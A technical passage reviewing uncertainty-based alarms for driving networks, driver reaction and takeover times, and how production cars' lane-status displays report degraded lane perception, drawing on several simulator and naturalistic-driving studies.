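Engineers can catch more failures early by loosening the alarm threshold, but this also causes many more false alarms. When Stocco, Weiss and colleagues raised SelfOracle's target false-alarm rate from 1% to 5%, recall rose from 56% to 77%. False alarms in normal driving rose from 0.2% to 4.6% of windows, or from about two an hour to nearly one a minute. Waiting for more evidence before raising an alarm reduces false alarms but shortens the warning time.

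Changing the threshold or persistence rule only trades missed failures against false alarms, whereas a better score can reduce both, as the ensembles did compared with SelfOracle.

### What carries over to lanes and objects

The methods for turning a score into an alarm and measuring the alarm's performance apply to any perception score. The detection rates are harder to generalize because, in all three studies, the monitored network turned an image directly into a steering angle. Grewal and colleagues leave systems with separate perception and planning for later work.

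Disagreement about a steering angle directly concerns what the car will do, whereas disagreement about a lane line may not matter, for instance if the line is 80 metres away or the car is following its own predicted path. In the 2021 version of openpilot, the closest equivalent is the uncertainty of the lane points in metres, which Jiao and colleagues compared across dropout passes. The current version predicts the curvature of the path directly, which makes it more like DAVE-2 than the older openpilot was. An ensemble could compare predicted curvatures in the same way, but this would require running several large networks.

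For object detection, these steps work only after the detector has found the object. A monitor can track a detected vehicle's score and raise an alarm when it drops, but a pedestrian the detector never finds has no scores to smooth.

The definition of failure differs too. In these simulations, a car failed when it left the road or hit something. A car on a highway crosses its lane line before it leaves the road, so an alarm three seconds before the simulated failure would give less than three seconds' warning of a lane departure.

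None of the three studies included an adversarial attack. A dirty road patch might make several networks disagree, because its pattern targets one of them, or it might mislead them all in the same direction. Then the variance would stay low while the car left its lane.

### A warning that was too short

A more recent paper, *AutoAgent0* (2026), shows what a persistence rule can do in traffic. It presents a supervision system for driving networks and compares it with several alternatives, including an uncertainty monitor. All of them supervised the same network, SparseDriveV2, which proposes many possible paths and scores each one.

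The uncertainty monitor used the planner's scores for the 32 best paths. Half of its risk value came from the entropy of those scores, which is highest when all paths score equally, and half from the gap between the best two. The team set the threshold at about 0.923 using 40 routes that it left out of the comparison. The monitor updated 20 times a second, stepping in after three consecutive high values and stopping after five low ones. Because the scores came from the planner, the experiment tested the alarm rule rather than perception confidence.

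That threshold is hard to reach. Suppose the network assigns a probability of 50% to each of two paths, one that brakes and one that drives on. The entropy over the 32 options, on a scale from 0 to 1, is then only 0.2. If a tie between the top two options counts as the maximum of 1, the combined risk is 0.6, which is well below the threshold, so the monitor would not raise an alarm.

In one test, a pedestrian stood in the car's lane. The monitor produced a warning, but it did not last for three consecutive updates (a tenth of a second), so the monitor did not intervene and the car hit the pedestrian. The study does not show how early the warning appeared, so it is impossible to tell whether a rule of one or two updates would have prevented the collision. Even after an alarm, the monitor could replace the planned path only if its own proposal passed a safety check and scored higher. Two alternatives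 that used the positions of detected objects completed the same route without a collision. In another scene, with animals crossing the road, the uncertainty monitor did not trigger.

Making the rule looser could have caused harm elsewhere, because the monitor already made the car complete fewer routes. The comparison covered 160 simulated routes. A route counted as a success if the car finished it without a collision or another serious violation:

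| Supervision of SparseDriveV2 | Routes completed successfully | Driving score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8% | 66.7 |
| Braking when a safe distance is violated | 55.6% | 69.5 |
| Speed control that predicts other road users' motion | 48.8% | 67.7 |
| Uncertainty monitor | 46.3% | 67.6 |
| AutoAgent0 | 83.8% | 80.7 |

With the uncertainty monitor, the car completed 28 fewer routes than with no supervision, but its driving score rose by about one point. The score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor for violations. One likely reason the car completed fewer routes is that unnecessary braking left it stuck until it ran out of time. The study shows this happening with the speed control, but does not break down the failures for the uncertainty monitor.

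Each car drove each route only once, and the team built the competing monitors itself, so the exact ranking may be unreliable. AutoAgent0 also had an advantage unrelated to alarms, because it could steer around an obstacle or reverse.

A separate test in the study comes closer to isolating the alarm's effect. The team first added only a rule-based check, which compared each planned path with the output of an independent object detector and stopped the car if no path passed. Collisions fell from 0.445 to 0.095 per route, but the success rate also fell, from 63.4% to 60.0%. The team then added checks to find missed objects and remove false ones. Collisions fell to 0.050 per route and the success rate rose to 74.0%, although the car could still only brake when no path passed.

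## The time between the machine's signal and the driver's response

When an alarm sounds, the driver still has to notice it, understand what is wrong, decide what to do and move the wheel or the pedal. Research on road-patch attacks allows 2.5 seconds for this, and by that standard most of the alarms described so far come too late for the driver to respond. But one kind of official source gives 2.5 seconds as an average and another gives it as a cautious upper value, and neither figure applies to a driver who is only supervising.

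### Where the 2.5 seconds comes from

Sato and colleagues took their figure for driver reaction time from California's handbook for commercial drivers, which allows 1.75 seconds for the brain to recognise a hazard the eyes have seen and 0.75 to 1 second to act. *Controlling Speed*, from Georgia's licensing agency, gives the same numbers, as averages. At 55 mph, a vehicle covers 142 feet while the driver recognises the hazard and another 61 feet before the driver brakes. To avoid exaggerating their attack, Sato and colleagues did not use the 3 seconds given by British guidance and the US National Safety Council.

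Road designers also use 2.5 seconds, to calculate how far ahead a driver must be able to see in order to stop. This is longer than 90% of drivers need, according to *Engineering and Technical Concepts*, a guide from FHWA, the US federal highway agency. Normal times run from about 0.75 to 1.5 seconds, with a mean of 1.1 seconds. AASHTO (1994), the state highway officials' association that publishes the design manual, explains that the value should be larger than the average because it has to cover nearly all drivers.

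Measurements support the lower average. Corada's *Characteristics of Emerging Road and Trail Users and Their Safety* cites a study by Johansson and Rumar of 321 drivers who expected to brake. These drivers took 0.66 seconds on average, though about one in ten took 1.5 seconds or longer. Drivers who did not expect to brake took about a second more. *Driver Perception–Brake Response in Stopping Sight Distance Situations* reports four studies in which drivers braked for an unexpected object. The mean response time was about 1.1 seconds, and 95% of responses came within 2.0 seconds.

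A reaction time of 2.5 seconds is more than twice the average for someone who is driving by hand and brakes for a visible object. The strong road patches push a car out of its lane in about 0.9 seconds. That is still too fast for a driver who reacts in 1.1 seconds, but the margin is 0.2 seconds, compared with 1.6 seconds for a driver who takes 2.5.

Sato and colleagues argue that a supervising driver is slower than that. In ordinary driving, people steer constantly but brake only occasionally, so braking, unlike steering, starts from rest. With lane centering on, the hands are passive too, so the researchers apply the braking time of 2.5 seconds to steering. They expect the true figure to be well above this because people come to rely on the automation. They cite a simulator study modelled on Tesla's Autopilot, in which 40% of drivers failed to avoid a crash that came 6.2 seconds after the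 automation stopped working. A driver who responded within 2.5 seconds would have had at least 3.7 seconds left to avoid it.

That result is better evidence than the handbook that supervising drivers respond slowly. The type of road also suggests slow responses. People mostly use Level 2 systems on highways, and AASHTO expects drivers to be less alert on limited-access highways than on city streets, where something could happen at any moment.

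### Noticing, understanding, deciding and acting

The National Academies' *Sight Distance* (2025), a set of guidelines for road engineers, divides the response into perceiving the hazard, thinking about it, and starting the manoeuvre. Researchers can film a driver's eyes and record pedal use, but they cannot directly observe understanding and deciding, so they have few separate times for those two steps.

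Moving visual attention to a new place takes 0.15 to 0.33 seconds. This is the quickest part of noticing, and the driver first needs a reason to look there.

The difference between expected and unexpected braking is the best clue to how long drivers take to understand and decide. A driver who expects a signal to brake has almost nothing to work out, so the 0.66 seconds mostly cover noticing the signal and moving the foot. The extra second for drivers who weren't expecting it is probably mainly time spent understanding and deciding, although people also take longer to see things they don't expect.

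The handbooks allow 0.75 to 1 second for the acting step alone, but drivers who expected to brake completed the whole response in 0.66 seconds on average. The handbook numbers look more like safe values for teaching than measurements of each step.

A driver's response time depends heavily on how easy the hazard is to notice. The National Academies guidelines give 1.6 seconds for an obstacle that is clearly visible and straight ahead, and 5 seconds or more for one that blends into the background or starts outside the driver's line of sight. A dirty road patch is grey on grey and looks harmless, so the longer time applies.

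An alarm could save much of this time because the driver wouldn't have to find the hazard first. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* offers some support. In this simulator experiment, 30 people took over from an automated car in 18 scenarios that varied the visibility, the gap to the vehicle ahead and that vehicle's acceleration. They took 3.12 seconds on average (standard deviation 0.62). Visibility made no significant difference, probably because they were responding to the car's request and didn't need to spot anything in the fog.

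### When the car gives no warning

In a silent failure, the car gives no alert, so the driver has to notice the problem unaided. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) studied silent steering failures in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*. In a simulator, participants watched an automated car enter a bend with a radius of 80 m. At some point in each 15-second trial, the software added a constant error to the car's rate of turn, and the car began to drift towards the edge of the road. Participants took over by pulling a paddle behind the steering wheel. The researchers suggest that a real car might fail like this if it lost one lane boundary and followed another marking, as can happen in roadworks.

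Each failure was graded by its time to lane crossing, which is how long the car would take to reach the edge of the lane if nobody acted. Half of the 48 failures used four severities, six times each. The other half covered a wider range so that participants couldn't learn what to expect. In some blocks, participants also had to listen for certain letters and count them, which occupies the mind but not the eyes.

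The time left when the driver takes over is

time to lane crossing at takeover = time to lane crossing at failure − response time

If a failure would take the car off the road in 4.7 seconds and the driver responds after 2, the driver has 2.7 seconds left to straighten out. Mole and colleagues prefer to measure this remaining time rather than response time alone, because a 2-second response leaves ample time in some failures and too little to stay on the road in others.

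Participants took over before the end of the trial in 85.6% of the trials that counted. Some of the other trials ended without an accident, since in the mildest failures the car was still on the road when the trial stopped. The milder the failure, the later people responded and the more their response times varied. A weak drift takes longer than a strong one to tell apart from ordinary steering. Response times and their spread also depended on whether the driver was counting letters.

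Mole and colleagues found few earlier experiments on silent steering failures. In those experiments, drivers generally responded within about 1 to 2 seconds when the need to steer was urgent and obvious, but could take much longer to steady the car. Motorways are mostly straight, and in one study drivers responded more slowly and less consistently on straight roads than on bends.

The spread of response times matters as much as the mean. Suppose half of all drivers respond in 1 second and the other half in 3 seconds, and the car leaves its lane after 2.5 seconds. Half of the drivers leave the lane, even though the mean response time is 2 seconds. When Mole and colleagues included how response times vary between people and from one occasion to the next, their model predicted high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible failures.

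Real drivers would probably do worse than the participants, who supervised the car for only 15 seconds at a time and encountered an error in every trial, though sometimes a tiny one. Someone an hour into an uneventful drive has no such reason to watch for drift.

### Takeover times after a request

Most takeover research covers cars that drive themselves under limited conditions and ask the driver to take over when those conditions end. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) reviewed 100 articles on the subject in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. They measure takeover time from the request to the driver's first deliberate input, which studies usually define as turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of its travel.

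A 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues covered 520 cases from 129 studies. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the means for individual cases ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Because that range is so wide, the average reflects the mix of experiments more than any one driver's response time.

Three studies in the review, by Körber, Li and Yoon and their respective colleagues, show where some of the differences come from:

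| Study | Driver and situation | Mean takeover time | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Körber | Younger, light traffic, no other task | 2.58 s | 0.97 s |
| Körber | Younger, heavy traffic, no other task | 3.52 s | 1.17 s |
| Körber | Younger, heavy traffic, on the phone | 3.66 s | 1.24 s |
| Li | Younger, light traffic, reading | 3.61 s | 1.79 s |
| Li | Older, light traffic, reading | 4.33 s | 1.84 s |
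| Yoon | All ages, on the phone, visual request | 2.56 s | 1.10 s |
| Yoon | All ages, on the phone, audible request | 2.32 s | 1.29 s |

Heavy traffic added almost a second to drivers' response time in Körber's study, and a phone conversation on top of it added very little. In Yoon's study, drivers responded about a quarter of a second faster when they heard the request to take over than when they saw it. Age made a clear difference in Li's study, where the drivers had been reading, but none in Körber's.

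Takeover times are typically skewed, with a long tail of slow responses, so a warning timed for the average driver would come too late for many others. If the times of the older drivers who were reading in Li's study followed a lognormal curve, a common shape for such data, one in 20 of them would need more than 7.8 seconds. For Körber's younger drivers in heavy traffic with nothing else to do, the same calculation gives 5.7 seconds.

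These numbers could be too high or too low for a Level 2 system. Its driver should already be watching the road, and so should respond faster than someone who is reading. But participants in takeover studies get a clear request to take over, whereas a Level 2 driver may get none.

Drivers' response times in real cars can be quite different from those in simulators. Liang, Calvert and van Lint calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that Favarò and colleagues collected from four manufacturers. The manufacturers' individual averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. The drivers were probably trained testers whose job was to expect trouble, so 1.14 seconds is closer to a best case than to an owner's response time.

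### Takeovers on ordinary roads

Everyday driving has no such clear starting point. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026), the largest recent collection, contains 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models. openpilot was driving in about a third of the 20-second clips. In the rest, the car's factory system was driving and the openpilot device only recorded.

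Wang and Zhou reviewed the clips by hand and kept 6,206 takeovers in which the driver carried on in the lane or behind another vehicle. This excluded takeovers for exits, turns and red lights, which are common and unrelated to a failure. In 65.6% of the takeovers with braking or steering, the driver began to act while the assistance was still switched on, so most of these drivers weren't responding to a signal that the system had switched off.

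These data don't give a response time because there is no alarm to count from, but they do show what happens after the driver steps in. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance disengaged. In 78.5% of them, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. For drivers who braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the handover, because a gap keeps shrinking until the car behind has slowed to the speed of the car in front. A takeover time therefore leaves out part of the danger. If a driver starts braking 1.1 seconds after an alarm, the time to collision might keep falling until about 2.3 seconds after it.

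Wang and Zhou also fitted a model of human braking to what drivers did after taking over, then used it to simulate how a person would have driven during the assisted approach before the takeover. Takeovers were more likely when the car closed on the vehicle ahead faster, relative to the distance left, than it would have with a person driving. Drivers seem to step in when the car does something they would not do. A falling confidence score gives them no such cue, at least until the steering or speed changes.

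The recordings include openpilot's lane-line probabilities for each clip. Openpilot was in control in a third of the clips, and researchers could use these to check whether the probabilities tended to fall before drivers took the wheel. Wang and Zhou focus on braking and following distance and do not address that question.

### A timeline at 20 m/s

In the simulator run by Liang and colleagues in 2021, the lane scores fell about 10 m before the dirty road patch, or 0.5 seconds at 20 m/s. Adding the average of 0.9 seconds that the strong patches needed to push a car out of its lane gives

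0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 seconds

from the falling score to lane departure, 1.1 seconds less than the 2.5 seconds that Sato and colleagues allow the driver.

The sum may count part of the approach twice. Sato and colleagues do not say exactly when they start timing, but in their recorded scenarios the patch is 7 m ahead of the car in the first frame. If they start timing at that frame, the 0.9 seconds already include the time taken to cover those 7 m. Only the other 3 m of the 10 m should then be added, which take 0.15 seconds at 20 m/s and bring the total to 1.05 seconds.

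The attack took longer in their simulator tests. At 20 m/s on a local road, the car took 1.36 seconds on average to hit an oncoming truck. The car started at least 50 m before the patch and would need 2.5 seconds to cover that distance, so the 1.36 seconds must be measured from a point partway through the run, though again it is unclear where.

| Assumption | Falling score to start of clock | Attack time | Total |
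|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded scenarios, clock starts at the patch | 0.5 s | 0.9 s | 1.4 s |
| Recorded scenarios, clock starts 7 m before it | 0.15 s | 0.9 s | 1.05 s |
| Simulated truck collision, clock starts at the patch | 0.5 s | 1.36 s | 1.86 s |
| Simulated truck collision, clock starts 7 m before it | 0.15 s | 1.36 s | 1.51 s |

All four totals are below 2.5 seconds, and the driver gets only part of each because the alarm waits for several low-confidence frames in a row before sounding. Waiting for three frames takes 0.1 seconds. Waiting for 24, roughly the number needed in the earlier example to cut false alarms to one in 12 hours, takes 1.15 seconds, and the alarm would sound as the car crossed the line or shortly before.

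The driver also has to start steering back well before the line, because the car is already moving sideways. Suppose it accelerates sideways at a constant rate a, so that it has drifted ½at² after t seconds, and the driver then steers back exactly as hard. The car needs the same distance again to lose its sideways speed, so it ends up at² from where it began. A car that reaches the local-road threshold of 0.285 m in 0.9 seconds has a sideways acceleration of

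2 × 0.285 / 0.9² = 0.70 m/s²

To stay within 0.285 m, the driver has to act within √(0.285 / 0.70) = 0.64 seconds, 0.26 seconds before the car would have crossed the line. Steering back harder would give the driver a little more time, but with some risk of overcorrecting.

If the total is 1.4 seconds, a three-frame rule and this correction leave the driver about 1.04 seconds to respond. Drivers in the braking studies took 1.1 seconds on average, so roughly half of supervising drivers would be too late even if they were as quick as people driving by hand. With the longest total, 1.86 seconds, most drivers that quick would probably respond in time, but the average participant in the takeover studies, who took 2.72 seconds, would not.

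These figures come from separate experiments, and nobody has measured the whole sequence in one car. The drop in confidence comes from a single plotted run, and the 0.9 seconds comes from recorded clips with different patches and speeds. The response times come from people in other cars who were mostly braking, and for other reasons. The total could easily be off by half a second in either direction. An error that large would change how many drivers respond in time, but a warning to the driver would still be a poor defence against a strong patch.

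An alarm might even delay some drivers' responses. A driver who hears it 10 m before the patch looks up and sees a straight road with some dirt on it. Most people in the survey by Sato and colleagues would not have taken over at that sight. To be useful here, the alarm would have to be an instruction to take the wheel, which the driver could follow before understanding the danger.

### Fog and other slow failures

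The sums come out quite differently when conditions get worse gradually. Suppose fog thickens over a minute and the lane score falls steadily from 0.95 to 0.50, the point at which the car can no longer hold its lane. The score then falls by 0.0075 a second. An alarm at 0.70 would sound

(0.70 − 0.50) / 0.0075 = 27 seconds

before the failure, time for the car to travel more than 500 m at 20 m/s. That is enough for nearly everyone. In an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton, which Wang and Zhou cite, takeovers without any urgency took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Waiting for 24 low frames would cost only 1.15 of the 27 seconds, so this alarm could also be far more selective than one meant for a sudden failure.

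The example assumes that the confidence score falls as visibility falls. Detectors that were never trained on fog can keep giving high scores while they miss objects, and then the driver gets no warning, however slowly the fog arrives.

Liang, Calvert and van Lint find that takeovers improve as drivers get more time, but get worse again when the warning comes unnecessarily early. They propose predicting how long a given driver will need in a given situation and adding a buffer. For one of the slow older readers, that might be 7.8 seconds plus a 3-second buffer. In the fog example, the alarm could then be delayed until the score fell to 0.58, so it would not sound for passing mist that lowers the score only to 0.65.

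### Showing the driver how confident the car is

A car could also display its confidence all the time and let the driver judge when to pay attention. Three simulator experiments suggest that this can help.

In *Presenting System Uncertainty in Automotive UIs for Supporting Trust Calibration in Autonomous Driving* (Helldin, Falkman and colleagues, 2013), 59 Swedish drivers supervised an automated car in snow. One group saw a continuous display of how well the car could cope, and the other did not. Drivers with the display took control faster when they needed to, even though they spent more time looking away from the road. They also trusted the car less.

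In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013) tested a symbol that appeared when the automation was uncertain, with drivers who were also busy with other tasks. When the automation failed, drivers who had the symbol kept a longer time to collision than those who did not. They also had a better idea of what the system could not do, but they trusted it more.

The two results on trust conflict less than they seem to. A display that shows when the car is reliable and when it isn't gives people reason to distrust it in the snow and trust it the rest of the time, so their overall trust rating can rise or fall. It matters more that trust falls when the car is unreliable, and the faster or safer takeovers are better evidence of that than any questionnaire.

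Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019), in *Automation Transparency*, showed participants uncertainty as a stylised heartbeat with a number beside it while they worked on a visual search task. Participants looked at the road more when uncertainty was high, and their takeovers were safer, but the display significantly increased their workload and interfered with the search task. For a Level 2 driver, who shouldn't be doing a search task anyway, the interference matters less than the added workload.

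None of these experiments used live output from a perception network. They tested whether people can use accurate information about uncertainty, and people seem able to. They don't show what happens when the display indicates low uncertainty while the network misses a pedestrian. A driver who has learned to look away while the displayed heartbeat is slow could then be worse off than one with no display.

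A visual display also works only if the driver looks at it. Mole and colleagues point out that a failure with a purely visual alert is in effect silent if the icon is outside the driver's view. If a driver glances at the display every five seconds, the chance that a glance falls within the 1.4 seconds between the drop in confidence and lane departure is 28%. When one does, an average of only 0.7 seconds would remain. In the fog example, the same driver would look at the display at least five times in the 27 seconds. A continuous display therefore suits slow changes, but sudden changes need a sound or a vibration.

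### What false alerts do to the response

False alarms are again a problem when the warning is a sound or vibration. In the earlier SelfOracle example, only about one alarm in 430 would have been correct, and few people would keep grabbing the wheel in response to alarms that were almost always false.

Liang, Calvert and van Lint cite a warning by Huang and Pitts that drivers may mistake an early request to resume control for a false alarm and decide not to respond. When an alarm sounds 27 seconds before the fog gets too thick, the car is still driving well. A driver who waits to see what happens will see nothing wrong for some time, so at first they can't tell the alarm from a false one.

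Distrust also slows drivers who do respond. A driver who trusts the alarm completely could respond almost as fast as one who expects to brake, in about 0.66 seconds. A driver who has heard many false alarms will check the road first. If that check adds a second, as unexpected braking does, it cancels the time the alarm was supposed to save. The response then takes about 1.7 seconds, longer than the 1.4 seconds available before a strong patch pushes the car out of its lane.

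The harm a false alarm can do depends on how the driver is supposed to respond. Putting both hands on the wheel unnecessarily is a small nuisance that a driver might tolerate several times on a trip, but braking hard unnecessarily on a busy motorway is dangerous even once.

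## What production vehicles tell the driver when perception degrades

A driver can act on a perception model's falling confidence only if the car shows it, and most cars show very little. They report lane perception mainly through a dashboard symbol that changes when the system finds or loses the lane. A study of Toyota, Hyundai and Honda cars and a US investigation of Tesla, both from 2026, suggest that drivers often don't get this information when they need it.

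### The lane symbol and the signals behind it

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Silence Is Not Assurance*, tested the displayed status of lane keeping assist, which steers a car to keep it in its lane. They cite figures showing that 86.3% of new US vehicles of model year 2023 had it, up from 1.4% in 2015. Their method, CANDID-LKA, compares the displayed status with the driver's steering and openpilot's confidence in the lane lines during the same drive.

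The recordings come from OpenLKA, a public collection of drives in recent production cars. Yang and colleagues used its OpenLKA-Failure subset, which contains 4,947 one-minute clips (about 82 hours) in which lane keeping was difficult. Some clips come from rental cars driven around Tampa, Florida, in 2024, and the rest from comma.ai users across the United States. In each car, a comma.ai device on the windscreen logged the car's internal messages and openpilot's lane confidence. A vision-language model then labelled the lighting, the road surface and the condition of the lane markings from video of the road.

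Of the 41 car models in the data, only 16 broadcast a lane status that the researchers could decode, and each make encodes it differently:

| Make | What the car broadcasts | What counts as "not detected" |
|---|---|---|
| Toyota and Lexus | One of four display states | State 2 (states 1 and 3 mean "detected") |
| Hyundai | A confidence level from 0 to 3 | Level 0 |
| Honda | A probability from 0 to 1 | Any value below 0.5 |

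Toyota's fourth state, 0, appears only when lane keeping is inactive, so the researchers left it out. They also dropped three models with unusable data, including a Toyota Alphard whose status never changed. After further checks, they had 39,800 seconds (about 11 hours) of data from 13 models. Only one of these was a Honda, with 74 minutes of data.

Only Toyota's signal is a display state. The other two are graded scores with a cut-off, and the symbol on a Honda dashboard may not switch at exactly 0.5. The term "displayed status" therefore slightly overstates what the study measured in the other two cars.

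### How the status responds to worn and hidden markings

A useful status should read "not detected" more often as lane markings get harder to see. Across all cars, after adjustment for other conditions, the status read "not detected" in about 30% of seconds when something covered the markings and 20% when they were clear, a difference that could be due to chance. Faded and low-contrast markings made almost no difference overall.

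The overall figures combine makes that behaved in opposite ways. Hyundai's status read "not detected" in 23% of seconds on faded markings and 14% on clear ones, and Honda's did so in 9% and 5%. Toyota's read "not detected" less often on faded markings (21%) than on clear ones (31%).

To see how a status can improve as the paint gets worse, Yang and colleagues separated how often it switches to "not detected" from how quickly it switches back. In the long run,

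share of time "not detected" = loss rate / (loss rate + recovery rate)

where each rate is the chance of a switch in the next second. For example, a loss rate of 1% and a recovery rate of 4% give a share of 20%. If the recovery rate rises to 9%, the share falls to 10%, although the system loses the lane just as often. Toyota's status seems to behave like this on faded markings, since it switched to "not detected" about as often as on clear ones but recovered faster. The difference in recovery was not statistically significant.

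Hyundai's interruptions lasted a median of 14 seconds on faded markings and 5 seconds on clear ones. Many of those on faded markings probably lasted longer than recorded, because 63% were still going when the one-minute clip ended. Honda's lasted 3 to 4 seconds in all conditions.

The vehicle model mattered more than the driving conditions. A statistical model that used only the vehicle model predicted the status with an area under the ROC curve of 0.73, where 0.5 is chance. Adding lane markings, light, speed, traffic and the other driving conditions raised it only to 0.80. A driver who has learned what the symbol means in a Hyundai therefore can't assume it means the same in a Toyota.

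### Judging three signals without knowing the truth

Measuring how often the status is wrong requires knowing when the markings were hard to see. No such record exists, because visibility depends on wear, light and the camera, and people would disagree about which markings count as hard to see. Yang and colleagues therefore used a latent-class model, a method from medicine for estimating the accuracy of several imperfect tests when none of them is certain to be right.

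The model assumes that each second has a hidden state, degraded or good, and that three signals give evidence about it:

- The status reads "not detected".
- openpilot's confidence in the lane line is below 0.5.
- The driver steers hard within the next three seconds, with a torque in the top 5% for that vehicle.

Each signal has a sensitivity, the share of degraded seconds in which it is present, and a specificity, the share of good seconds in which it is absent. Under the model's assumptions, the signals err independently within each hidden state, so the probability of any combination of signals is a sum of two products, one for each state.

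The study's own estimates show how this works. They put the share of degraded seconds at 13%. Sensitivity and specificity are 47% and 84% for the status, 80% and 99% for openpilot's confidence, and 29% and 94% for hard steering. Consider a second in which the status reads "detected", openpilot's confidence is low and the driver does not steer hard:

degraded: 0.13 × 0.53 × 0.80 × 0.71 = 0.039

good: 0.87 × 0.84 × 0.01 × 0.94 = 0.007

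This combination should make up 4.6% of all seconds, and about 85% of those seconds should be degraded. The actual share in the data was about 4.4%.

In practice, the software starts with random guesses for the sensitivities and specificities, calculates how likely each combination is to be degraded, uses those likelihoods to update the guesses, and repeats this until the values settle. Yang and colleagues ran it from ten random starting points.

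A good fit doesn't show that the errors are independent, because the model has as many unknowns as the data have independent numbers. Three yes-or-no signals have eight combinations, whose shares must add up to 100%, so only seven of the shares are independent. The model's seven unknowns are the share of degraded seconds and two values for each signal.

The two cameras may well not be independent, since both film the same road and a scene that confuses one may confuse the other. Yang and colleagues refitted the model with three assumed strengths of this link, and the sensitivity of the status fell from 47% to between 39% and 45%. Sensitivity stayed between 45% and 50% when the cut-off for low confidence was set anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7.

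Bends create a different link between openpilot's confidence and hard steering, which these checks do not cover. Confidence is low more often on bends, and drivers steer hard there whatever the state of the lane paint. In the model, this agreement counts as evidence that both signals are accurate. That would make openpilot's confidence look more accurate than it is, and would probably make the status look less accurate than it is.

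A direct count, which uses neither the model nor the driver's steering, gives a figure close to the model's 47%. openpilot's confidence was low in 4,054 seconds, and the status read "not detected" in 1,818 of them, or 45%. But this count treats openpilot's confidence as the truth, and the model nearly does too, because its hidden state follows that confidence closely. The comparison of 80% with 47% is therefore less impressive than it looks, because it comes close to measuring openpilot against its own confidence.

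### How much the status missed

| | All cars | Toyota and Lexus | Hyundai | Honda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded seconds reported as "not detected" | 47% | 46% | 44% | 79% |
| Good seconds reported as "detected" | 84% | 75% | 89% | 98% |
| "Not detected" reports that were right | 30% | 24% | 40% | 67% |
| Low-confidence episodes with no report at all | 50% | 50% | 54% | 10% |
| Seconds per hour with "detected" but low confidence | 216 | 271 | 209 | 37 |

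The first three rows come from the latent-class model, and the last two are direct counts. An episode is a period of at least two seconds in which openpilot's confidence stays low. The overall figure of 47% is quite uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 34% to 62%.

The status also gave false alarms. Per 1,000 seconds of this driving, 130 were degraded, and the status read "not detected" in 61 of those and in 139 of the 870 good seconds, so only about 30% of its "not detected" reports were right. As Yang and colleagues point out, the share would be lower on easier roads. If only 2% of seconds were degraded and the status were otherwise as accurate, about 6% of these reports would be right.

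Honda did much better on every row. On that car, the status caught slightly more degraded seconds than openpilot's confidence (79% against 72%). But part of Honda's lead may come from the encoding, because the study compares Honda's lane probability with openpilot's, both thresholded at 0.5. Toyota's display state is coarser and may depend on more than the camera. The makes were also driven on different roads, and one Honda model can't represent the whole brand. Still, the result is good evidence that a fuller report is technically possible.

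When the status did report a low-confidence episode, the median delay was 0 seconds, or 1 second for Honda. Yang and colleagues conclude that the status tends to report an episode promptly or not at all. Some of this promptness is probably coincidence, because a status that reads "not detected" in 16% of good seconds will sometimes already read that way when an episode begins.

The recordings contain no sign that drivers reacted to the symbol. A hard steering input followed a "not detected" report 1.65 times as often as a "detected" one, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for how sharply the road was about to bend. Drivers may still have responded to the symbol by watching more closely or putting both hands on the wheel, but the researchers measured neither.

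### What the car did in silent seconds

Yang and colleagues call a second "silent" when the status reads "detected" but openpilot's confidence is low. In 78% of silent seconds the driver was already steering, mostly through a sharp turn at about 29 km/h, so a missing warning matters little in those seconds.

In the other 22%, or 48 seconds per hour of driving, the driver applied little steering torque, so the lane keeping system was probably steering. The researchers used each vehicle's median torque as the threshold. Checked against Toyota's logs of when the system is steering, this threshold separated driver steering from system steering well. About two thirds of these low-torque seconds were on straight road, and most were in towns. Only 55 of the 500 were on highways.

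The researchers measured the standard deviation of the car's position in the lane over the next three seconds. The median was 12.2 cm after a silent second, and 4.2 cm after a second in which the status read "detected", openpilot's confidence was not low, and the driver again steered little. A car drifting steadily to one side would move about 42 cm in three seconds to produce the larger figure and 15 cm to produce the smaller one. On a highway, a centred car is 73.5 cm from the lane line, so a 42 cm drift would cover more than half that distance.

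Much of the gap arises because the silent seconds occurred on very different roads from the others, at a median speed of 36 km/h rather than 92 km/h. Adjusted for speed, bends and vehicle model, the difference was 5.4 cm, which the researchers describe as about 60% more. That percentage implies an adjusted baseline of about 9 cm, rather than the 4.2 cm median. On straight roads alone, the adjusted difference was 6.4 cm.

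Unfortunately, the lane position comes from the same openpilot camera system whose confidence was low. When that system is unsure where the line is, its estimate of the car's position jumps around even if the car drives perfectly straight. Independent errors add as squares, so a true variation of 4.2 cm and a measurement error of 11.5 cm would appear as

√(4.2² + 11.5²) = 12.2 cm

An error of that size would explain the whole raw difference without any extra movement of the car. The researchers also report that the measured position ranged over more than 50 cm in 46% of the windows after silent seconds, compared with 6% after the others. This doesn't establish that the car moved more, because 30 independent noisy readings with a standard deviation of 12.2 cm would typically span about 50 cm.

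Yang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and call the result an association. They note that the difference was just as large on clear markings and in daylight, where the readings are most reliable. But openpilot's confidence was low in those silent seconds too, so its readings were probably poor however clear the markings looked to a person. They propose repeating the measurement with high-precision positioning and a map of the lanes, which would settle the question.

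The confidence scores also come from openpilot, which was only running in the background. The factory camera has its own lens, position and network, and it may have detected the line clearly when openpilot's confidence was low, so the factory display may have been correct during some of the silent seconds. The study shows that two systems on the same road often disagree about whether the lane is visible, and that the driver sees only the factory system's result. It can't show how often a factory system kept "detected" on the display when its own confidence was low, because that would require the manufacturers' internal data.

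### Tesla's degradation detection

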